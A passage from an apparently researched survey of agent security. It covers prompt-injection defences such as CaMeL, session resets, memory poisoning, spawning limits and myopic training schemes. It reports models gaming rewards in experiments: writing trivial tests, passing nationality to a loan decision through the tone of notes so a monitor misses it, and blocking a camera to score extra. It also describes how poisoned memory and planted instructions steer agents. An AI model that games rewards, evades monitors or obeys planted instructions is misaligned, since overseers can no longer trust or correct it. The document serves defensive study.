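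2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and attaches a tag recording that it came from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the message goes out. If not, CaMeL can ask the user.

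If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the privileged model never receives that instruction, so the program does not change. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return the wrong address, which the policy checks before anything is sent.

CaMeL's tags also record who may read a piece of data. A policy receives the requested call, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). If the user had asked the agent to attach a confidential report, a policy could allow the message only if Bob had permission to read the report. An ordinary list of approved recipients would not check whether Bob may read that particular report.

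Someone still has to write and maintain these policies. Willison worries that users will find this difficult, and that frequent questions about unfamiliar addresses will bring back approval fatigue.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. The original evaluation counted only two planted instructions as successful, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines both. One was a scoring error, in which the benchmark counted a quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack. In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document. CaMeL's designers had excluded such cases, because an agent told to follow a document cannot independently tell which of the document's instructions the user wants.

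In later tests, the restrictions interfered more with ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks, or about 3%, succeeded against it.

CaMeL lowers task success partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. The program therefore has to account for what each tool will return and what might go wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) added a description of every tool's output to help with this, then tested CaMeL on groups of cooperating agents. CaMeL still reduced success on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and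 Claude Fable 5, which suggests that models that plan better are less affected by the restriction.

Those tests used the fixed program but no policies on data, so they leave out any work that policies would have blocked. A fixed program keeps an attacker from adding steps, but it cannot prevent the existing steps from carrying the wrong data. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks collapsed.

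The same weakness appears when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a branch to the plan, but a misleading image on a web page could steer the agent into the wrong branch. Data policies are hard to apply here because a click has no fixed meaning.

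CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the first agent can include text it treats as untrusted data in its message to the second agent, which then reads that text as a request from its user. They solved this by sending instructions and data separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but this may only mean that the benchmark's attacks were too weak for it.

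Ray showed that a check before each tool call cannot enforce a rule requiring a confirmation after every payment. If the whole program is written in advance, software can check whether it includes the confirmation. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's program into a map of all the paths it could take, and software checks the map before the agent calls any tool. If a path includes a payment but no later confirmation, the system can reject the program and ask the privileged model to repair it. This ensures that the plan includes the confirmation, but the confirmation may still fail when the agent tries to send it. The map simplifies loops, which can lead the software to reject some safe programs.

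Neither design has worked as well for agents that act through a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of shell-based adaptations of both on five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each setup. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also reduced success on ordinary tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models where this was measured. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but they fit a wider difficulty with the shell. One command can combine many actions, and rules written for tools with clearly defined inputs do not transfer easily to it.

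### What official guidance asks

Governments began to issue specific advice on limiting agents in 2026. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for organisations in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published an expanded version in May. The framework distinguishes an agent's action space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent with powerful tools may have little autonomy if a person approves every step.

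IMDA asks organisations to give agents "only the minimum tools and data access needed" for their tasks. It prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions, so an organisation should block a tool that an agent should not use rather than tell the model to avoid it. IMDA also says that permissions should expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

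IMDA also recommends human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions such as deleting data permanently, making payments and sending messages. For a mail agent that answers dozens of routine enquiries a day, approving every message would soon produce the fatigue that Anthropic observed. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos requires approval for only some of its internal IT requests. It sorts them by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review is practical. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and these are audited every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

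The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more cautious. It recommends "never granting" agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access", and gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission. The agencies say that organisations should restrict agents to an approved list of tools and tool versions. They warn against checking permissions only at startup, because a decision that was correct then may be wrong by the time the agent acts. They also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that organisations should expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages and reduce them after failures.

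The two documents differ most on which tasks are suitable. The cybersecurity agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. IMDA allows for riskier uses with stronger controls, and its case studies include a payroll agent built by Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, a human resources director chooses which employee records the agent may use and sets the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and keeps salaries and bank details out of the agent's context. These controls are strict, but payroll and the contents of most business mailboxes would be hard to describe as non-sensitive.

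## What does a session reset erase, and what survives it?

Limits on actions determine what an agent can do during a session, but what it can carry into the next one depends on where it has left information. Suppose the mail agent finishes on Tuesday and software then destroys the machine it ran on. The agent's scratch files disappear, but the messages it moved stay where it put them, and a task it scheduled for Thursday will still run.

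| Where state can sit | Does ending the session and destroying its machine clear it? | What else the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Yes | Keep the harness from reloading the old message history |
| Server-side caches | Not if they sit on other machines | Empty them, or give each session its own |
| Working files | Yes, unless they are on lasting storage | Attach no lasting storage, or wipe it |
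| Memory files | No | Inspect, restore or delete them |
| Credentials | Only the copy on the machine | Use short-lived credentials and cancel them |
| Scheduled tasks | No | Find and cancel them |
| Other agents it started | No | Find and stop them |
| Outside services | No | Undo the changes, or keep later sessions from reading them |
| Model weights | No, but use does not change them | Control which session records go into training |

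A cache stores earlier results so that a computer does not have to produce them again. Model providers often cache the processed form of recent text. This cache is used only when the harness sends the same text again, so it saves time without adding anything to the context window. A cache of web pages is riskier because it could give Wednesday's session a page with a planted instruction that the site's owner removed on Tuesday.

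If a developer later trains a model on records of the agent's sessions, those sessions could influence the new weights, and wiping the agent's machine would not remove that influence.

### How to carry out a clean reset

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs agents for other companies on a service called AgentCore Runtime. It gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine of its own. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a session goes through these steps:

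1. The customer's application sends a request with a new session ID, and AWS starts a microVM for it.
2. Later requests with the same ID go to the same microVM, so the agent can build on its earlier work.
3. AWS shuts the microVM down after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total, unless the customer changes these limits or stops it sooner.
4. AWS destroys the whole microVM and clears its memory.

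A session reset works even if nobody knows what the agent changed inside the machine, because destroying the machine removes hidden files along with obvious ones.

However, an AWS session can continue after its microVM shuts down, because its ID remains valid and a later request with that ID runs on a new microVM. The new microVM starts empty by default, but since March 2026 customers have been able to keep the agent's files. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) presented the change as an improvement because an agent's work previously "was lost when a session stopped".

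AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* states that AWS deletes such files if nobody uses the session for 14 days or if the customer updates the agent. Customers can also attach a file system that several sessions and agents can use at once and that lasts until the customer deletes it. To get a real reset on this service, a developer therefore has to use a new session ID each time and attach no storage that later sessions can read.

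AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* also makes customers responsible for matching session IDs to users. If a customer's software attaches the wrong ID to a request, the request can enter another person's session, however well AWS separates the machines. Customers also have to manage the risk of stolen credentials, because any code inside a microVM can obtain the agent's credentials. Destroying the machine deletes the local copy, but a copy already sent elsewhere keeps working until it expires or somebody cancels it. Anthropic's single-session tokens limit this risk.

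AWS also offers hosting on larger machines in the customer's own account. There, agents in the same session share a machine and its files, with no security boundary between them, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*. Customers should therefore give agents separate sessions unless the agents can trust one another.

Starting a new machine for every run takes time and memory, which adds up when a developer trains an agent in many environments at once. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding reset for training, which leaves the application running and replaces only one environment's data. Software stops new requests, waits for unfinished work to end, and builds a clean copy of the data from an unchanging base. It switches to the new copy only when every part is ready, and rejects any late request meant for the old one. This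 design used about a ninth as much memory per environment as standard containers.

The saving adds a risk because the software needs a list of everything that can change, including databases, browser profiles and caches. Anything missing from the list could carry information from one episode to the next. Yan and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping a private copy of files that the list does not cover individually.

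### Temporal isolation, and checking that the reset worked

A failed reset may show no symptoms, because an agent can work normally with an old file still on its machine. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) therefore includes checking in its design for multi-agent systems. One of the design's six constraints, temporal isolation, limits each run to a single pass through a business process, such as the review of one résumé. When the pass ends or someone aborts it, the agents lose their working memory, and software restores their persistent memory to the last state known to be sound. The next pass gets a new identifier and starts from that state, so an instruction hidden in one résumé to mark down later applicants would not carry over through working memory.

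The agents can still learn from experience. After each pass, an agent submits the plan it followed, and a separate verifier compares the plan with the logs. The agent may keep the plan in persistent memory only if the two match. A match shows only that the agent described its actions accurately. ElBendary acknowledges that a malicious plan would match the logs if the agent had carried it out, so this step relies on other checks to stop the agent beforehand. A bad plan that gets through becomes part of the state that later resets restore.

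Ordinary software, rather than a language model, has to verify the reset, because a planted instruction cannot cause ordinary software to approve it. ElBendary argues that these rules together keep one pass from contaminating the next, provided the reset mechanism works and can be checked, and no agent can tamper with the logs.

The assumption about the reset includes much of what a developer would want to prove. A program can compare the files on a new machine with a fixed reference copy. Confirming that nothing remains elsewhere is harder, because the program would need a complete list of the places where the agent could have written data. ElBendary's arguments are informal, and nobody has yet tested the architecture on a working system.

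### Why the useful work survives

Takashita used the inventory of one coding agent's tools to count how many classes of effect would outlast a reset. Six of the ten would: changing the code repository, changing outside services, publishing, sending messages, scheduling future work and starting other agents. Of the agent's 143 tools, 66 can produce at least one of these effects, 72 leave no state behind, and five leave files that last only until the session ends.

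Removing the six tools for reaching the network closes none of these channels. A message or a change to an outside service must still travel over a network, but presumably the harness sends it rather than the sandbox, so blocking only the sandbox's connections would leave that route open.

The scheduler is unusual because it lets the agent restart itself with a message the agent wrote earlier. Someone who inspected the agent between sessions would find nothing running and no context to delete, but the scheduled task would still start on time.

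These counts have the same weaknesses as the rest of the inventory, and Takashita did not observe a reset. The result could differ in another product. For example, files in the sandbox count as temporary here, but they would survive on AWS if the customer had attached session storage.

The six channels are hard to close because they carry the work that the user asked for. If a reset undid a coding agent's changes to the repository, the session would have achieved nothing. When the mail agent files an invoice, it changes an outside service, and Wednesday's session needs to see that change to avoid filing the invoice again. An agent whose job is to change things therefore cannot fully follow Lampson's memory rule.

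A developer can still make some of these channels safer by limiting what later sessions read, because information left in a repository or mailbox affects a later session only if that session reads it. If the mail agent writes a weekly report for its owner, later sessions do not need to open the old reports, so the harness can block them from doing so. Blocking reads does not stop scheduled tasks or other agents, which run whether or not a later session reads anything.

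### Agents that start other agents

Resetting one agent does not stop the agents it has started. If they can start others in turn, their number may grow faster than anyone can stop them. Takashita modelled this growth in the way that biologists model the survival of a family line. Each agent makes b requests to start another agent, and the harness approves each request with probability p, independently of the others. On average, each agent then starts

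m = bp

new agents, and the expected size of the nth generation is mⁿ. If m is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the population dies out. If m is above 1, it may grow without limit. With b = 4, the threshold is an approval rate of 1/4, or 25%.

Takashita simulated the case of four requests per agent and counted how often the population reached 100,000:

| Approval rate | Average new agents per agent (m) | Share of simulations reaching 100,000 agents |
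|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 27.5% | 1.1 | 23% |
| 37.5% | 1.5 | 72% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 99.7% |

If the harness grants each request with a 22.5% chance, a population averages ten agents in total, including the first, before it dies out. At 27.5%, many populations still die out by luck. For example, there is about a 28% chance that the harness refuses all four of the first agent's requests.

Even if a person refuses seven out of ten requests, four requests per agent give an m of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is enough for growth. If people approved new agents as often as Claude Code's users approved its permission requests, about 93% of the time, two requests per agent would be enough.

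Takashita concludes that refusals are unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim is misleading, because refusals may be the only reason the approval rate is below the threshold. The model also treats each decision as independent, but a person who notices a flood of requests may start refusing all of them, and a harness can keep a record of what it has already refused.

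A limit on the total number of agents works at any approval rate. Software has to enforce it automatically because growth can be fast. In simulations with m = 3, the population typically passed 100,000 in 11 generations. The harness can also end growth after one generation by letting only agents that weren't started by another agent use the tool for starting agents.

### Memory that is meant to last

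Many agents keep notes for later sessions. The harness loads these notes when a session starts, or searches them for anything relevant to the task, so an instruction planted in them can return after a reset.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent carries out a planted instruction in later sessions. They added the instruction to a single tool result in the first of a series of sessions and did not intervene again. Each later session began with a fresh context window and whatever the memory system retrieved. They tested five memory systems on 93 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 15–46% of the series. When they refined the instructions for each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%.

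Four of the five systems stored the original instruction in some form almost every time, so the differences mostly arose after storage. One of them, Graphiti, stored it in 98% of the series but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions, because it returns facts about relationships rather than complete records. When an agent acted on the instruction, the memory system might also record that action as a new entry, so deleting the original would not remove every copy.

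The instruction had a weaker effect when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. It never took effect with the system Letta, but with another system, Memora, it still took effect at least once in 45% of the series.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving memories more freely helps agents with long tasks but exposes them to more poisoning. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups the defences by whether they apply when the agent stores a memory, retrieves one, or is about to act on one.

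Microsoft advises developers to confirm that the user wants something remembered before an agent stores it, and to avoid creating memories automatically from untrusted sources. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* warns against checking only what users submit, because tool results and messages from other agents can also enter memory.

Even a thorough screen can miss false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested one that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate benchmark. It rejected none of 360 plainly worded false statements, such as a claim that a user with 20 playlists had 15. They made up only 1.2% of the memory but cut the agent's accuracy on questions from 85% to 30%. A screen can recognise an instruction by its form, but it usually needs another source of facts to detect a false statement.

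AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends separating memories by user, session and agent, so that a bad entry reaches fewer sessions. It also recommends giving sensitive entries a cryptographic signature that software checks whenever the agent reads them. The signature reveals later tampering, but an entry that was false when the agent saved it will still pass the check. A history of earlier versions helps investigators find out when the agent saved such an entry and what it changed.

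Anthropic expects more products will need to screen an agent's stored context when a session starts. Software can also prefer memories from trusted sources, but Karunanidhi found this difficult to tune. One such system's standard setting made no measurable difference. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system excluded all of them and accuracy fell to 4%. The mail agent would face the same problem, since real and false changes to a supplier's address both arrive by email.

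*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. With no defence, the planted items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of this difference came from what each model saved to memory. A filter that searched new memories for suspicious keywords did not change any model's results.

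Motwani then showed the models labels marking each memory as trusted or untrusted. With the labels, the planted items succeeded in at most 1% of cases for four models, but in 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When a model had one trusted and one untrusted entry, it always chose the trusted one if it used either. The failures occurred when only untrusted information was available.

In the final test, software outside the model enforced the labels. The user had to confirm any untrusted detail, such as a bank account number, before the agent could act on it. All the planted items failed against five of the models. About 5% succeeded against Llama, all because the simulated user approved one in ten of the bad requests. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

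Enforcement also lowered the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Most of the drop came from legitimate details that had arrived from outside, each of which took one exchange with the user to confirm. The agent then remembered the detail as the user's own statement. A mailbox owner would therefore have to confirm a supplier's new bank account only once, but if the owner confirmed a fraudulent one, the agent would trust that too in later sessions.

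## Does a reset remove the incentive to plan beyond the session?

A reset clears an agent's context window but not the preferences that training built into the model's weights. If training rewarded actions that pay off in later sessions, the agent may keep choosing them after every reset, even with no record of having chosen them before.

### Forgetting the past and ignoring the future

Suppose a developer trains the mail agent by reinforcement learning and wipes its memory every night. If the agent spends the whole day answering mail, it earns 10 points. If it spends part of the day discouraging customers who send difficult emails from writing again, it earns only 6 points that day, but the next day's mail is easier and earns 8 points more. Without a memory, the agent cannot tell one day from another, so it does the same thing every day.

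| What the agent does every day | Day 1 | Each of days 2–5 | Five-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all the mail | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Discourages difficult customers | 6 | 14 | 62 |

If the developer trains the agent to maximise its five-day total, the agent will learn to drive customers away. It won't remember doing so, but it doesn't need to, because the customers will have stopped writing. If the developer trains it on each day's reward alone, it should learn to answer the mail, which earns 4 points more that day whatever happened the day before.

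An objective's horizon is how far into the future it counts reward. Researchers call an objective myopic if it counts only immediate or near-term reward. Memory and horizon are separate design choices. The mail agent trained on its five-day total has a long horizon but no memory, and an agent can have a complete memory but a short horizon.

### A boxed agent with a one-episode objective

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent with a complete memory and a short horizon. They were concerned that a very capable agent could earn the most reward by seizing control of whatever issues the reward, which might mean overpowering people. BoMAI is theoretical because it needs far more computation than any real machine could do.

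BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for every step that remained. If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0, then at step j the agent chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

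rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

where rⱼ is the reward at step j. The sum stops at the end of the episode. The agent does keep its full history from earlier episodes and learns from it.

The informal argument for safety is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power in the outside world would not increase them.

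However, the agent plans with a learned model of the world, which may be wrong. In one possible model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which something outside the room could later alter. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. But under the second model, the agent could gain by persuading the operator to start a process outside the room that changes the stored number.

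Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models that need little memory to calculate what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory for this starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, two extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of 100. Memory used to calculate what happens between episodes doesn't count. A model in which outside events cannot affect the current reward can therefore postpone all its calculations about the outside world until the episode ends. The stored-number model has to work out some of those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

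The paper calls a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. It proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. It also proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes so that the agent can learn.

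The safety theorem needs two assumptions besides a sealed room and an untampered computer. First, the agent's collection of models must include a perfectly accurate one, which is why the collection has to be enormous. Second, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign must use more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

The memory assumption matters most, because the penalty achieves nothing if a dangerous model can be just as compact. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the above-average solutions they found. Tasks whose state consisted of two or three numbers needed networks 8 to 20 units wide, while two tasks with 24 numbers needed widths of 400 and 1,600.

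This evidence is weak. Those last two tasks have states of the same size, but one task's network is four times as wide as the other's. Comparing separate tasks also does not show that modelling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues "certainly do not claim to settle the matter", and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

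In 2019 Cohen invited criticism of an early version of the theorem in an online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. One commenter pointed out that the theorem proves less than the intuition behind it suggests. Because it is about the long run, it could hold simply because each dangerous attempt exposes a faulty model, which the agent then abandons. The agent would make a finite number of dangerous attempts, but one might be enough for a disaster.

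The later versions rest on different assumptions, but their theorem still gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and his co-authors argue informally that the agent would be safe much earlier, because they expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

The short horizon can also make the agent's answers worse, because it gives the agent a reason to keep the operator inside. A commenter imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes and the agent says so, the operator will leave and the agent will lose all the remaining reward. With 20 steps left, an honest answer could lose it up to 20 points, so it would say no.

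The operator can reward only answers that sound right. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that the design produces answers that look good to a person rather than answers that are good. Cohen accepted that it suits only tasks the operator can judge without leaving the room. One proposed variant puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

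### Two ways to reward an oracle

An oracle, which can only answer questions, raises the same problem if its reward depends on what happens after people read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracle designs, both of which use episodes.

Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose its users want a forecast o of some quantity F, such as a company's profit:

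1. The oracle produces its forecast.
2. With a small probability, software hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the true value of F and scores the forecast against it. The episode then ends.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the software hides the forecast and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for reporting the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². Whatever a forecast does to its readers, the oracle's reward in that case is 0, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

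Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 when nobody sees a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 makes it earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, which comes true only because people read it (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

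The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained wrong, because they describe a world in which nobody reads them. People often want such a forecast when it serves as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prove false, because people act on it. The paper also describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for planning.

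The design works only for questions whose answers software can score without being manipulated. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The design also requires that users not put the same question to a second oracle after the software hides the first answer, because the first oracle could then improve its score by predicting how people will react to the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the software hides 1% of the answers, the oracle learns only from that 1%.

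The low-bandwidth oracle instead chooses from a short allowlist of answers that its users already consider safe. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list L contains companies on a stock exchange, and the users want to know which stock will perform best over the next week. The reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not define r(o), but it appears to be the rank of the chosen stock at the end of the week. With five companies, the oracle would earn 1 for choosing the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

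People read this oracle's answer before the week is over, so it can still gain by influencing them. Naming a little-traded stock might attract enough buyers to make it the best performer. The list limits the harm an answer can do but does not remove the incentive to influence readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best.

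They also insist that the reward cover only one answer. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits of information, but two answers in a row carry 10 bits and allow 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked for safety. If the reward depends on both answers together, the oracle could gain by splitting a harmful message between them. Using a separate oracle for each answer does not solve this, because both would gain from completing the message. The users have to score one answer and shut down the oracle that gave it before they start the next.

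### How an outer training loop restores the incentive

The mail example assumed that training on each day's reward produces an agent that ignores the next day. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this depends on the training method. They based their test on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would gain if both cooperated. In their version the agent plays against its own previous choice:

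| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and his co-authors trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects. Cooperating means giving up reward now for more later, as the mail agent does when it drives customers away.

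The agents had no memory. Each consisted of a single number that set its probability of defecting. With ordinary training they almost always passed.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the training itself. They used population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, the agents are ranked by their reward on the last step of the interval. The worst fifth are then replaced with copies of the best fifth, and small random changes are made to the agents' learning rates.

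The ordinary training inside this loop treats the previous choice as fixed, so it pushes every agent towards defecting. The outer loop compares whole agents, and an agent that tends to cooperate now has probably also cooperated on the previous step. If an agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated before, and p/2 is the reward the agent gives up by cooperating now. An agent with p = 0.8 averages a reward of −0.1, while one with p = 0.2 averages −0.4. The outer loop therefore tends to copy the more cooperative agent. With large populations and short intervals, this selection often outweighed the ordinary training, and the agents learned to cooperate.

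Krueger and colleagues also found the effect with an outer loop other than population-based training. This loop maximised the total reward over an interval of steps, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each choice, failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its previous choice mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting, so cooperating can look about as good as defecting. This happened only under particular starting conditions. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

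As a remedy, the researchers moved the agents between copies of the environment at every step. An agent's cooperation then benefited whichever agent arrived next, so the outer loop selected less strongly for cooperative agents. Cooperation fell almost to its level under ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in some tests with small populations and the shortest interval.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news service whose software predicts which articles people will click. The software can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing the audience until it is easier to predict. With the outer loop, the software became accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Moving the software between audiences did not help, probably because the audiences had become so different that the best predictions for one no longer suited another.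 The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so it shows how an outer loop can strengthen such an effect but not how large the effect is in real news services.

A company can run an outer loop without thinking of it as training. Suppose it resets its mail agent every night, tries several versions, and each month keeps the one with the best customer ratings. A version that drives away difficult customers may win because the remaining customers rate it higher, even if every version forgets everything overnight and its training counted only one day's reward. The effect may be small, since choosing among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than copying among hundreds of agents, but the resets don't prevent it.

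### Short horizons with a supervisor's foresight

A short horizon also removes the reward for useful planning. If the mail agent's training counts only the current day, the agent has no reason to leave helpful notes for tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep some of that planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step in state s, training favours the action a that maximises

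r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences. An overseer could approve of a helpful note and disapprove of discouraging customers, so the agent would learn to plan ahead only in ways the overseer understands and supports.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want and that work only in combination. Farquhar and his co-authors prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but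 not by preparing to cheat later. MONA also applies between the steps of a single episode, where a session reset has no effect.

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, so the size of the difference is hard to generalize to other settings.

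The second task resembles a session reset in which one note carries over. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor read each rewritten application and penalised any mention of nationality.

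With ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its notes. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions became much worse, which confirmed that it was using nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference. The same monitor inspected the notes in both cases, so the improvement came from removing the reward for hiding information in them.

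In the third task, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera so it could push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the original team released for a neural-network version. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training, but with MONA it cheated in none and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

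These results depend on how the overseer forms its judgement. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a second, unchanging model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval score. The first model soon learned to signal nationality to the second through tone, and the cheating returned. An overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether an action looks sensible, which rules out many convenient ways of scoring actions automatically.

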